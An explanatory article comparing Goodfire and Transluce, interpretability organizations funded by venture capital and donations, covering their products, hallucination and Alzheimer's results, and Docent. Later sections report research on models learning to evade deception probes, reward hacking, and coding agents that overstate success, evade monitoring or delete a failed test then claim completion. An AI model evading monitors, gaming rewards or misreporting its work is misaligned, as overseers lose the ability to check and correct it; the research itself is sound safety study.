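# Nonprofit and venture-backed interpretability organizations: money, computing power, staff and openness

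## What interpretability organizations do and how they are paid for

Interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. A large language model answers questions through long chains of arithmetic, using billions of numerical parameters set by training rather than rules written by engineers. Interpretability researchers try to find out which parts of that arithmetic produced a given answer, and whether changing them would change the answer. Much of this work happens inside the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Specialist organizations outside them rely mainly on either donations, as the nonprofit Transluce does, or venture capital, as the company Goodfire does.

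### From a wrong answer to a tested explanation

A reader's comment under Transluce's founding letter gives a small example of the usual steps. The reader had asked Llama, a model from Meta, how many times the letter r occurs in "berry", and Llama had answered zero. Llama is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect its trained parameters, so an outsider can look at every number it computes while producing an answer.

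Researchers begin by recording those numbers, which they call activations. Each unit in the network is a neuron, and it has one activation for each word-piece the model processes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small member of the family, has roughly 459,000 such neurons, so a question of twenty word-pieces yields about nine million activations, too many for anyone to read directly. Researchers therefore look for neurons that track a recognisable concept, usually by collecting the passages on which a neuron is most active and checking what they have in common. In the berry case, an interface had already attached descriptions to the neurons and grouped the active ones, and the reader noticed clusters to do with currency and Indian cities. These clusters suggested that the model was treating "Rs" as the abbreviation for rupees.

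Researchers test a hypothesis of this kind by changing the activations and running the model again. When the reader suppressed the currency and city neurons, Llama correctly answered that "berry" has two. Switching a component off is called ablation. Researchers also use steering, which pushes an activation up or down, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, such interventions test whether a component is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour "on a specified distribution", meaning a stated range of inputs. This test covered only one question, so it is decent evidence that those neurons contributed to that mistake, but very little evidence about how Llama handles spelling. A serious test would use hundreds of spelling questions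 and also suppress equally large groups of unrelated neurons, since almost any disturbance might change an uncertain answer.

Neurons are often awkward things to study, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the sharing. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few elements from a large set, and those elements are its features. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

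x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction the autoencoder learned in training, each f is the strength of that feature on the current text, and b is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty on the strengths, which drives nearly all of them to zero. One set in the public catalogue Neuronpedia has about 16,000 features, of which 37 on average are active at a time. It comes from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. With such a set for Llama, the berry investigator could look for a single rupee feature instead of a cluster of neurons.

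Labelling thousands of features by hand is slow, and much of the field's effort has gone into automating it. According to *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), early work gave a language model passages that activate a neuron or feature and prompted it to describe what they share. Later systems are agents that also devise their own test inputs. In December 2024, Steinhardt reported in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* that an inexpensive set of open-weight models had produced neuron descriptions at or slightly above human quality. Other work, on activation-to-text methods, trains models to describe another model's activations, or answer questions about them, in ordinary language. Automation let one reader investigate "berry" without first studying hundreds of thousands of neurons.

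Donors and investors who fund interpretability are paying for research whose methods are still in dispute. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in design, goals and experimental settings complicate conclusions about how effective sparse autoencoders are. Researchers also disagree about how models are organized inside. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes Nick Cammarata's argument that the apparent tangle inside models may follow a logic that researchers have misread. For example, a neuron in an early image model responded to both cars and cats, and on his account it was detecting a V shape common to the two. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch, and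 Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

### Goodfire

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, introduced itself in August 2024. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, described it as a start-up building tools to help developers debug AI systems. It had three founders. Eric Ho, the chief executive, had earlier founded the recruiting company RippleMatch, and Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, had been RippleMatch's founding engineer. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, had founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

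In 2024, Goodfire's stated purpose was to advance humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems. It now states a broader mission, to "build the next generation of safe and powerful AI", with interpretability as the means of understanding, learning from and designing models.

Goodfire calls itself a public benefit corporation, a for-profit US company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. It does so in the 2024 announcement, in its *About Us* and in its February 2026 press release, which Venture Capital Access Online published as *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026). Goodfire's *Terms of Use* (2024) give the legal name as Goodfire AI, Inc., specify Delaware law and do not mention the status. This omission is not evidence against the claim, because Delaware lets a public benefit corporation keep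 a plain "Inc." name. However, all these documents are the company's own statements. The certificate of incorporation would show whether Goodfire is a public benefit corporation and which specific benefit its directors have to weigh.

Public benefit corporation status binds a company less than the name suggests. Delaware's statute requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the named benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. It protects directors who give up some profit for that benefit. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public who thinks directors gave up too little has no claim. The company must report to its shareholders on the benefit at least every two years, but it has no general duty to publish the report.

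### Transluce

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024 with three demonstrations of AI-driven tools. In their founding letter, they described it as "an independent research lab" that would build open, scalable technology for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest. Steinhardt, the chief executive, leads an AI safety research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, came from MIT and had already founded two nonprofits.

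Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* describes Transluce as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, named after the section of the US tax code that exempts charities. Such an organization has no owners and cannot distribute profits. It may pay salaries and sell services that serve its mission, but if it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable or public purpose. It also files a yearly tax return that anyone can inspect, which US law does not require of a private company.

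Wired, as quoted by MIT News, called Transluce "a nonprofit interpretability startup", but interpretability is now only part of its work. *Research*, Transluce's list of its output up to November 2026, has 29 items. Eleven concern training models for oversight, the category that includes its interpretability research. Ten are evaluations, which measure models' behavior from the outside, and five are investigations of AI agents' activity on the public internet. Goodfire has also expanded into biology and model training, so a comparison of the two organizations is only partly a comparison of their interpretability research.

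### What an investor buys and what a donor gives

A venture investor pays a young company for newly issued shares. Companies sell these shares in rounds, usually labelled seed, Series A, Series B and so on, and the price per share implies a valuation for the whole company. When Goodfire raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation in February 2026, the new shares came to about 12% of the company, assuming the valuation included the new money, as is usual.

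Start-ups seldom pay dividends, so investors get their money back only when somebody else buys their shares. Either another company acquires the whole business, or the business floats on a stock exchange. Investors can also sell shares privately, but the new holder then faces the same wait. Venture funds typically run for about ten years, so they need to sell within roughly that time. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had looked into buying Goodfire. At $5 billion, shares bought in February would have fetched about four times their purchase price, less the effect of any shares issued since. Investors in a public benefit corporation still need a buyer, but its directors can consider more than the price when one appears.

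This arrangement affects which work a company can fund, because its managers need a believable route to a value well above the last valuation, through either growing sales or a technology that an acquirer wants. Research that the company gives away can contribute only indirectly, by attracting staff and customers. Start-ups also commonly grant staff shares or options to buy shares, which could be worth a great deal or nothing after a sale.

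A donor to a nonprofit receives no shares or repayment, and at most a tax deduction. The nonprofit therefore has no deadline for returning the money and no investors who need it to become more valuable. It does have to persuade donors to give again, and they decide by judging whether the work did any good. A nonprofit also has no shares to grant, so its researchers earn a salary but give up any chance of a windfall.

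Nonprofits can also sell products and services. In a fundraising appeal about a year ago, Transluce said that this earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it hoped to grow it into a sustainable business. Donations would then subsidise public-service work "even when commercial incentives diverge". Nonprofits and companies differ legally in who may keep a surplus, but a nonprofit with strong sales can still come to depend on its customers.

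### Other organizations

Several other nonprofits have worked on interpretability. EleutherAI began as an online group of volunteers who trained open language models, and it has released models and tools that interpretability researchers use. FAR.AI, founded in 2022, has combined interpretability with research on how AI systems fail under attack. Timaeus was founded in 2023 to study how structure forms inside a model during training. The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, takes a more mathematical approach and looks for formal explanations of what networks compute. Jessica Rumbelow founded Leap Labs in 2023 as a commercial interpretability start-up, on a far smaller scale than Goodfire.

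Frontier developers run their own interpretability teams, which have direct access to models that outsiders cannot download. Anthropic has a large team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind moved over the preceding year from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them. An outside organization has to offer something that these teams do not, such as a service to companies without an interpretability team or a judgement independent of the developer.

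### Three positions on who should pay

People take three main positions on how to pay for interpretability work outside the AI developers, and the public evidence for judging these positions comes largely from Goodfire and Transluce.

Studying large models takes computing power and good engineers, and one argument for venture funding is that investors and customers supply both faster than donors can. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* makes the scientific argument that work with customers provides "empirical feedback from working on real models and applications", which a laboratory studying toy problems would lack.

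Transluce's founders argue that companies that build AI systems have a commercial conflict of interest, so they cannot be the main judges of whether those systems are safe. They say outsiders need tools to judge safety, and the public can trust the results only if independent experts can examine and improve those tools. If they are right, the public cannot trust results from a supplier that keeps its methods secret, however good those methods are.

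The remaining position is that nonprofits should do what the market leaves undone. Some results are public goods, which markets tend to undersupply because people can use them without paying and without using them up. For example, a public report on a dangerous behaviour in a popular model helps millions of people but has no obvious buyer. On this view, Goodfire and Transluce do different jobs, and a funder need not choose between the venture-backed and nonprofit models. This view is compatible with the belief that venture money brings scale. It conflicts more with the position of Transluce's founders on tools that a company can profitably sell and that the public also needs for oversight. The founders want those tools open to inspection, while a strict division of labour would leave them to the market.

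## The case for venture-backed interpretability companies

Goodfire's founders and investors argue that interpretability is urgent and expensive, and that companies will pay for it because it improves their models. If they are right, investors can fund the research faster than donors could, and developers will adopt the results even if no law requires it.

In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, published in April 2025, Eric Ho argued that nobody can fix the failures of AI models because nobody understands the mechanisms that cause them. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, which led the round, expected Goodfire to sell to enterprises that want to "understand, guide, and control their AI systems". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, another investor, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable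 and steerable. All three had a stake in Goodfire, so their statements explain the investment but are weak evidence that it is a good one.

The founders also think there is little time. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho predicted that researchers would fully decode neural networks by 2028, and anyone who believes that has reason to raise a lot of money early. In Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Tom McGrath complained that developers train a model at huge expense, evaluate it, adjust the recipe and train again, with little idea of what the model is learning. The models are also growing. That same month, Goodfire described collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters, 125 times as many as the Llama model in the "berry" example.

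In this argument, customers provide a test of interpretability tools as well as money. McGrath finds most proposed interpretability benchmarks uncompelling because they measure proxies with no clear link to outcomes people care about. He would rather ask whether the tools can make training produce the desired result. A customer with a faulty model provides a test of this that is hard to fudge, which is valuable because researchers still disagree about whether the field's main tools work. But customers test whether a fix is useful, and a fix can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Customers also bring only the faults they have noticed, such as a chatbot inventing facts, and they may never notice that a model behaves well only when watched.

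The claim about adoption depends on safety and quality being largely the same thing. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, the internals that make a model interpretable also make it more capable. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* gives the example of a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. OpenAI's expert testers had said before release that the model felt "off", and better debugging tools might have let them find the cause. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want that fault fixed, but the argument is much weaker for faults that don't hurt the developer's business.

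### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 as a hosted service that let programmers inspect and steer Meta's Llama 3.3 70B without running the model themselves. By April 2025 Goodfire was describing Ember as a platform for many kinds of model. Ember no longer seems to be on sale under that name. In September 2026 the product menu on Goodfire's website listed only Silico, with versions for language models, for life sciences, and for robotics and vision.

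Silico grew out of the "model design environment" that Goodfire announced in February 2026, a workspace that Goodfire's researchers share with customers. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes one component of this environment that maps the training process and looks for flaws, and another that monitors models in use. Silico adds an AI agent that plans and runs the experiments. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, enterprise customers pay $1,000 a month per seat, while projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily reach seven figures. Goodfire also plans special prices and grants for safety researchers.

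Much of Goodfire's publicly described partner work is in biology. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, had Goodfire study its DNA model Evo 2, and Arc co-founder Patrick Hsu credits the tools with extracting "novel biological concepts". Goodfire is also reverse-engineering genomics models with the Mayo Clinic. For Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, it built detectors for personal information in text that users send to AI agents. Its funding announcement also names Microsoft as a partner but doesn't describe the work. These partnerships show demand. Two results include enough numbers to judge what the methods achieve.

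### Cutting hallucinations with internal features

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as fact. Training it to stop takes a lot of labor, because somebody has to check every claim in a long answer. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried a less laborious source of feedback: the model's activations, which often carry information about whether a claim is doubtful even when the text shows no doubt.

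The team, all at Goodfire, used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with access to web search, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and marked the ones it classified as hallucinations. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read activations, to predict those marks. One probe locates claims and another estimates the chance that each is false. When that chance is high, the system prompts Gemma in a separate context to keep, retract or correct the claim.

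Reinforcement learning then improves these repairs. Gemma writes many attempts, and training makes the kinds that earn high rewards more likely. Two more probes supply the reward, one for retractions and one for corrections. They are applied to the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes each attempt, so the model in training cannot raise its score merely by changing its own activations. The team multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance to discourage repairs that score highly on the probe but make no sense.

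The strongest version of the system writes 32 candidate repairs for each suspect claim and uses the probes to choose one. It produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma.

| System | Fewer hallucinations than the original model |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Trained model, with repairs kept outside the running text | 31% |
| Original model, with monitor and repairs placed in the text | about the same as the row above |
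| Trained model, with repairs in the text and 32 candidates each | 58% |

When it raised its Series B, Goodfire said it had used reinforcement learning to cut a model's hallucinations by half. On its own, the trained model, Gemma, hallucinates 10% less, though readers could easily take the claim to mean that it hallucinates half as much. The largest share of the reduction, 35 percentage points, comes from inserting corrections into Gemma's answer as it writes, which makes it more careful in the rest of the answer. Attaching a monitor to the original model was enough to achieve over half of the full reduction.

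The result is still useful, and the team checked several ways it could have been misleading. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not improved by saying less. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 to have Gemini check the claims. This cost comparison does not show how well a model trained on Gemini's judgements would have done.

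The repairs were unreliable. The monitor caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and of those the system corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Gemini supplied the training labels and the final grades, using the same prompts and tools, so any consistent mistakes it made would inflate the system's results. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand to limit this. The experiment supports the claim that an interpretability signal can cheaply do work that developers want. It is weaker evidence for the value of customers, since the team chose the problem and used a model that anyone can download.

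### An Alzheimer's biomarker from a customer's model

Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, brought Goodfire a problem of its own. It had built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood, but Prima Mente did not know which signals the classifier relied on. It had thousands of candidates and limited laboratory time. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* describes how Goodfire embedded its researchers in Prima Mente's team to narrow down the candidates.

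In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire describes training a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and estimating how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. This surprised the team, which had expected methylation to matter most. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection, but Goodfire found no systematic use of them for Alzheimer's.

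An explanation of a model could still be useless for diagnosis, so the researchers built a much simpler classifier that does not use Pleiades. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs. They resampled the training data 100 times and kept the 11 inputs that were informative in at least 90 of the samples. They trained the classifier on data from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort.

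The score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Inputs to the simple classifier | AUROC on the 25 test subjects | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
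| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some signal, since its interval stays above 0.5. It is much less certain whether fragment length beats methylation, because 25 people are too few to separate the two confidently. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which suggests that it is not detecting degenerative brain disease in general.

The signal could also come from how the samples were collected. For example, blood that stands too long before processing picks up longer DNA from white cells as they break down. An independent cohort gives some protection against this, but Goodfire says that fragment length may reflect a confounder and that only laboratory work can establish a mechanism. Prima Mente was validating the biomarkers experimentally and planned to publish the results. In its funding announcement, however, Goodfire called the work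 "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. On these numbers, the result is a promising hypothesis, which interpretability helped to pick out of a very large set.

The project is good evidence for one part of the commercial argument, because a customer gave Goodfire a model, patient data and a question whose answer can be checked in a laboratory. But the benefit comes from working with Prima Mente, and a nonprofit with no shareholders could have signed the same agreement.

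### The dispute over intentional design

McGrath's essay proposes controlling what a model learns from each training example, which is more ambitious than repairing its answers. Each example produces a gradient, the set of small parameter changes that would make the model fit that example better. McGrath took a text in which the speaker does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate, and used a sparse autoencoder to break down its gradient into labelled features. Training on many such texts would teach the model mathematics, but also pirate talk and several incidental habits, such as encouraging language. Developers currently have to accept all of this or none of it. Under what McGrath calls intentional design, they could keep the mathematics and discard the rest. Another AI, working from written principles, might eventually make such choices for every example.

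McGrath acknowledges that deleting the pirate component from the gradient does not work, because the model learns the same thing another way. He says that other algorithms succeed and lists published methods that inspired them, but the essay does not describe Goodfire's own algorithms.

The day after it appeared, Satya Benson asked on the forum LessWrong whether this was an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz popularised in 2025. Benson's *Goodfire and training on interpretability* explains that if developers penalise a model for bad thoughts that a detector finds in its activations, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form that the detector misses. The model would be no safer, and its overseers would have lost a way of checking it. A commenter added that choosing among the components of a gradient helps only if one can interpret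 all of them, since otherwise the training pressure moves into whatever nobody understands.

McGrath accepts that naive versions of training against a probe fail in this way. He replies that modest changes can prevent it, and cites the hallucination work as evidence. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, the trained model's behaviour improved, and the probes still worked on it afterwards. He groups such methods under the principle of "not fighting backprop", meaning that training should make good behaviour easier for the model to learn than evasion. He would also use separate tools for training and testing. Tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, could guide training, while slower activation-to-text methods and interpretability agents would examine the finished model. McGrath concedes that this is hypothetical, that it would need extensive testing before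 anyone used it on a frontier model, and that tools built on shared assumptions could fail together.

*It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (Nanda, 2026) defends this research without endorsing the use of the technique on frontier models. Developers already train on imperfect proxies for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow this for a model's outputs but forbid it for its internals. Critics in the comments replied that the two cases differ because overseers would check internals last. If a model trained on its internals passes that check, there may be nothing deeper to examine. Much of this central disagreement can be tested experimentally.

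How the probe is used in training matters a great deal. Developers can have the optimizer calculate directly how to change activations to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, tested this on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models quickly learned to evade a fixed probe and kept the unwanted behaviour. Harmful answers became much rarer and honesty improved when the researchers kept updating the probe during training. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas instead. A newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty afterwards, about as well as in the original models. Nanda had expected repeated updating to be the more dangerous option, because it puts pressure on the model to become unreadable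 to any probe. These results are evidence against that, at least for small models and short training runs.

Goodfire's hallucination method uses the probe's score only as a reward, so the optimizer never calculates how to fool the probe. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* objects that training will still reinforce any output that happens to earn reward and escape detection. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training with deception probes. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of such experiments, the models sometimes learned to write deceptive text that the probe missed, for instance by presenting a cheat as a sensible engineering decision. Stronger penalties for triggering the probe and for drifting from the original model made honest behaviour much more likely.

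The same experiments showed that ordinary training can also make existing deception probes unreliable. Taufeeque and colleagues rewarded models for writing short programs in a setting where the models could see the test and copy in the expected answer. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even when no probe was used in the reward. A new probe trained on examples of this cheat detected it perfectly. Overseers will therefore have to renew their probes whether or not anyone adopts intentional design.

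However, renewing a probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour. Researchers can label false claims and harmful recipes, but they may have no confirmed examples of a model concealing its aims. Hallucination is also a favourable case for Goodfire, because a model can easily earn its reward by stating what it knows and admitting what it does not. In an experiment by Gupta and Jenner that the same review discusses, models were rewarded for harmful text that the probe did not detect, so they could not earn the reward honestly. They learned to evade the probe. About 30% of the effect remained when the researchers fed identical text through the original and trained models, so the activations themselves had changed.

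*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026) found that longer training can degrade the original probe even when a frozen copy of the model does the scoring, so a method that looks harmless in a short run may stop its monitor from working in a longer one. Prasad and colleagues trained for 360 steps, compared the reward probes before and after on a single run, and acknowledged that further optimization might change the result. Their evidence supports the method as they used it, but does not show that it would stay safe through a frontier developer's much longer training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from the same month, found no published end-to-end system that monitors a model's internals during training, intervenes and checks the result, all at scale.

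Critics also doubt that Goodfire's business will let it wait for better evidence. One commenter on Nanda's post could not see how investors expected Goodfire to make more than $1.2 billion in future profit except by helping to train frontier models. Nanda thought the profit was more likely to come from scientific discoveries or from customers who train their own models, and that frontier developers would find the methods too awkward to add to their training systems. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire, which The Information reported nine months later, makes his answer less reassuring. Goodfire sells both monitoring and training tools, and its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presented probes that catch models cheating on their tasks. A customer could use such probes to monitor a model or to train it. To maintain McGrath's separation of training and testing, Goodfire will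 sometimes have to stop customers from training on its best detectors, even when they would pay to do so.

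## The case for philanthropically funded public tools

Transluce's founders, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, want outsiders to check AI models with open tools, because developers have a commercial conflict of interest. They say these tools must use AI to keep up with AI, and that the work needs donations because customers will not pay for all of it.

### Outside assessment with open methods

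In *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (February 2026), Steinhardt argued that the work of developers' safety staff, however careful, is subject to the priorities of company leaders, who face commercial pressure and a race with rivals. Changing those priorities takes outside incentives, which he thinks public measurement can create. Oil and gas operations leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space, which led the EU to require satellite-verified standards for fuel imports. Steinhardt expects public scores for deception and sycophancy (flattering users) to make developers compete on them, much as official ratings made fuel efficiency a selling point for cars.

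Developers accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots. Ethan Perez of Anthropic, commenting on Transluce's fundraising appeal, called its work "among the best safety research out there". But OpenAI was writing about experts it invites, and if those experts keep their methods private, nobody else can check their findings.

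In their founding letter, Transluce's founders said they planned to release their tools as open source and apply them first to open-weight models, where other researchers could check the analyses. They would then work with developers and governments to raise internal assessments to the same standard as the public ones.

Publishing methods exposes their weaknesses. Steinhardt's January 2026 essay *Oversight Assistants* describes a model that Transluce trained to describe neurons. A reader asked whether the model had merely learned to get high scores from its automated judge. Steinhardt replied that the score measures how well a description predicts a neuron's real activations, but that the model was probably gaming the score to some extent. He added that the higher-scoring descriptions still looked better in manual spot checks. The reader could ask such a precise question because the method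 was public. However, if an evaluator tests a model that the developer has not released, other researchers can read how the test works but cannot repeat it.

### Why oversight would have to be automated

People do most of the checking of today's AI models, labelling their answers during training and running experiments on them afterwards, sometimes with a chatbot's help. Steinhardt argues that this cannot last, because the errors of smarter models are harder for people to detect. He proposes specialised models trained to help people oversee other AI systems. He expects general-purpose chatbots to become superhuman at this work only when AI systems are superhuman in general, which would be too late.

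Such models need a lot of training data. Steinhardt thinks it can be generated automatically, because many oversight questions are hard to answer but easy to check. For example, it is hard to find a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware into a user's program, but easy to confirm that a given request does so.

Transluce's investigator agents exploit this difference. An investigator writes prompts for the model under test, a judge model scores the responses against a description of a behaviour, and those scores are the reward for reinforcement learning. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) described a case in which an investigator posed as a depressed user and the open-weight model Qwen advised self-injury.

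Behaviours like this are so rare that nearly every attempt scores zero, which gives the investigator nothing to learn from. Transluce therefore uses a separate model to propose responses, and scores each prompt x and proposed response y as

log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) + λJ

Here p is the probability that the tested model would give this response, q is the probability of the response under the proposal model, J is the judge's score and λ sets the weight of that score. Transluce calls the average over many proposals the propensity bound. It rises as the investigator finds prompts that make the bad response more likely, so the investigator can improve before it has ever succeeded.

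The weak point is the assumption that answers are easy to check. A commenter on *Oversight Assistants* objected that nobody can easily verify whether a model is cheating in ways that fool expert programmers or deliberately underperforming on safety research. Steinhardt replied that he hoped such properties would break down into simpler ones that can be verified.

Specialised overseers might let a nonprofit do good safety work without building frontier models. As evidence, Steinhardt cites a small Llama model that was trained to describe neurons and outperformed the much larger GPT-4 at it. Describing neurons is a single narrow task, and broader oversight may be far more expensive. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a plan from July 2026, calls for about a trillion tokens of training data and eventually models of around 100 billion parameters.

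### What the donations are for

A company that builds tools for customers tends to work on the problems they pay to solve. According to Steinhardt, the mass market for checking AI systems focuses on toxic language, hallucinations and compliance. Demand for harder checks, such as whether an agent behaves deceptively over a long task, is growing but still new. He compares work on these checks to investing in solar power before it was cheap. Similarly, subsidised depots proved that there was a market for pasteurised milk, and commercial investment then drove down the cost.

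On this reasoning, donors are needed only until the market can support the work. Transluce's fundraising appeal seeks a long-term subsidy, which needs a separate argument. Companies that sell popular models have little reason to pay for unwelcome public findings about those models, and this would remain true even if companies started buying deception tests in large numbers.

Both cases show only that somebody other than the customer should pay, and a government could do so. In October 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute released a free open-source tool for studying the work of AI agents, which it introduced in *Transect* (2026).

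### How Docent works

Docent, Transluce's main product, has a similar purpose. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, and its transcript records every message, command and result. Steinhardt notes in *Analyzing long agent transcripts* that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word-pieces that models process. One collection in Docent can hold 400 million tokens, which would take a person roughly ten years to read full-time.

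A typical analysis goes like this:

1. The user loads a set of transcripts, with details such as the task, the model and the score.
2. The user describes a concern in ordinary words, such as whether an agent is reward hacking, meaning that it earns a high score without properly doing the task. Docent offers examples and follow-up questions until the concern becomes a rubric, an explicit procedure for deciding whether the behaviour is present.
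3. A language model applies the rubric to each transcript separately and records what it finds. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, it looks for agents that try to open files that do not exist, and notes why they did so.
4. A further step groups these findings, for instance by the underlying cause.
5. The user counts how often each pattern occurs and opens individual transcripts to check the findings.

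Writing the rubric can be hard because people disagree about, for example, what counts as sycophancy. Schwettmann suggests asking experts to criticise the rubrics for sensitive subjects. Users often have a coding agent set up the analysis, and Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents may misread data or pick examples that support a misleading story. Docent can therefore display every step for a person to verify.

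Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) is an example of what this makes possible. Terminal-Bench tests how well models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. On its public leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9%, below the 43.4% of its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. The Docent team reran the benchmark and found a gap of 11.4 points. They paired each failed run with a successful run by the other model on the same task, which gave more than 100 pairs. They then had a language model explain each failure.

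The explanations suggested that the newer model, GPT-5.1 Codex, was running out of time, so the team counted the timeouts. GPT-5.1 Codex had timed out in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex, and the benchmark's instructions did not mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex was 7 points ahead. The investigation took less than an hour.

The timeout rates are solid evidence that the leaderboard partly measured speed. The 7-point lead is weaker evidence that the newer model is better, because leaving out timeouts removes more of the newer model's runs, and it may have been slow on the tasks that were hard for it.

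### Who uses Docent

By December 2025, Transluce counted over 25 organizations that had used Docent. They included the developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines, the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, government evaluators, the investment firm Bridgewater Associates and university groups. Docent had also contributed to the safety analysis of Claude 4 before Anthropic released it in May 2025, and it was integrated with SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents. Transluce does not seem to have published a newer total, and in 2026 it still described Docent as a public alpha, an early version.

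These figures come from a fundraising appeal, and an organization that "used" Docent may have tried it once or rely on it every day. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave some outside support by commenting that Docent had been influential. There is decent evidence that Docent reached its intended users, but little evidence of how much their conclusions depended on it.

Transluce also uses Docent for its own public research. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the whole set. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so the rates may differ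 elsewhere.

### From internals to behaviour

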